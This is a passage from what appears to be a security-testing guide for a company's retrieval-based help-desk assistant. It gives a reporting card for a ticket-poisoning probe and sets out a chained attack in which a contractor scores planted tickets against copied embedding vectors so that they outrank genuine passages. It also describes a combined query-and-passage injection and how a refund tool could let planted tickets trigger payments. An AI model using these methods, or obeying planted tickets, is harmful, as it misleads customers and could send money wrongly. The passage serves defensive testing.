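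Repeated runs are useful if the company cares only about one question, such as the refund number. NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on similar questions in general. Running the refund question 40 times shows how often a customer who asks it would get the false number from those particular tickets, but provides almost no evidence about the return period or the address for cheques. Even 40 different questions may amount to fewer than 40 independent trials if one tester writes all the tickets in the same style, because the results may be correlated.

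### The reporting card

Xu and colleagues propose a minimum card for reporting security tests, so that readers can see which results are comparable. This is the card for the second poisoning probe.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Surface and layer | Attack on knowledge before retrieval; defence at retrieval |
| Objective | Integrity |
| Target | Fixed: 40 payment questions chosen before the test |
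| Attacker's knowledge | The exact questions, the embedding model and the new rule; not the wiki's text |
| Attacker's access | The ticket form |
| Budget | Five tickets per question, no trial questions |
| Victim's configuration | Copy of December 5, 2026; 100,000 passages; k = 5; cosine similarity; generator's exact version and settings attached |
| Assumptions | The approved pages are correct, and only the finance team can edit them |
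| Adaptive attacker | Partly: the tester knew the rule but didn't look for questions that the program fails to recognise |
| Utility | 86% of 200 ordinary questions answered correctly, 88% before the change |
| Latency | Median 2.2 seconds, 2.1 before the change |
| Result and uncertainty | 0 of 40; upper limit 7.2% at 95% confidence, if the trials are independent |

The utility row is there because an assistant that refuses every question would also score 0 of 40. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark of instructions hidden in web content, likewise reports how many questions a defended system can still answer and how much slower it becomes.

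The "partly" is the weakest point on this card. The program may not recognize "Who do I ring to get my money back?" as a question about a payment, and would then search the tickets as before. An adaptive tester would collect such questions first and aim the planted tickets at them. The company should also attach the stage counts and the control condition's results, although the minimum card doesn't require them.

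### A chained attack

One person can use both the contractor's entry and the customer's entry. The contractor has every vector in the index and can download the embedding model, which is enough to run the help desk's search at home without reconstructing the text.

1. The contractor turns "What number do I call about a refund?" into a vector and compares it with all 100,000 copied vectors.
2. Suppose the five best scores are 0.91, 0.88, 0.86, 0.85 and 0.83. A ticket that scores 0.84 would take the last place, and five tickets above 0.91 would take all of them.
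3. The contractor rewrites the tickets until they score above 0.91, without sending the help desk a single question.
4. The contractor files the tickets through the public form.

For the single-ticket attack in the first probe, this preparation could raise the retrieval rate from 80% to nearly 100%. Overall success would then rise from 36% to at most 45% (0.5 × 1 × 0.9), because half of the tickets would still fail the screen. The contractor could improve on that by reconstructing some genuine tickets and imitating their style.

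The company records such chains by adding two fields to each entry, one for what the attack requires and one for what it gives the attacker. HD-INVERT-01 requires a copy of the vectors and gives the attacker passage text. The copy also reveals the scores to beat, which would help with HD-POISON-01. Moving to a private embedding model would break the chain, because the contractor could no longer score new tickets, but it wouldn't stop attempts to reconstruct text from the old vectors.

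*PIDP-Attack* also tests an attack that combines text added to the user's question with planted passages. In one example, the added text turns a question about laws passed in 2010 into one about the director of the film *Inception*, and the planted passages support the wrong name. An attacker has no obvious way to alter other people's questions to the help desk, but a browser extension that rewrites them would provide one.

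### Events that reopen the document

| Event | What may change | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| The company indexes a new source, such as solved chats or incoming e-mail | Who can write to the corpus, and who may read the result | Attacker models and both probes |
| The assistant gets a tool, such as one that issues refunds | A wrong answer becomes a wrong action | Assets, harms and the catalogue search |
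| The company or the provider changes a model | Every measured rate | Baselines and all probes |

A new source can be easy to overlook because it may look like a minor improvement. For example, after Slack AI began to draw on uploaded files in August 2024, attackers may no longer have needed an account. The filter wouldn't help the company notice this kind of change, because the help desk's sources already count as open and adding e-mail leaves all 35 risks unchanged.

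Tool access would add only one thing to the filter's output, a surface for which the catalogue lists no attacks. The company would have to search for newer research on agents, write its own entries, and reconsider old ones. For example, if the assistant had a refund tool, an attacker who planted a ticket might no longer need to deceive a customer, because the ticket could be written to make the assistant send the money.

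A new embedding model changes which tickets outrank which pages, and a new generator may repeat claims that the old one left out of its answers. The company will know when it replaces the embedding model, but the provider may update the generator without an obvious announcement. Running a few fixed questions every month, with and without planted tickets, would help the company detect such a change. Repeating the same questions lets it compare the system's current answers with earlier ones.
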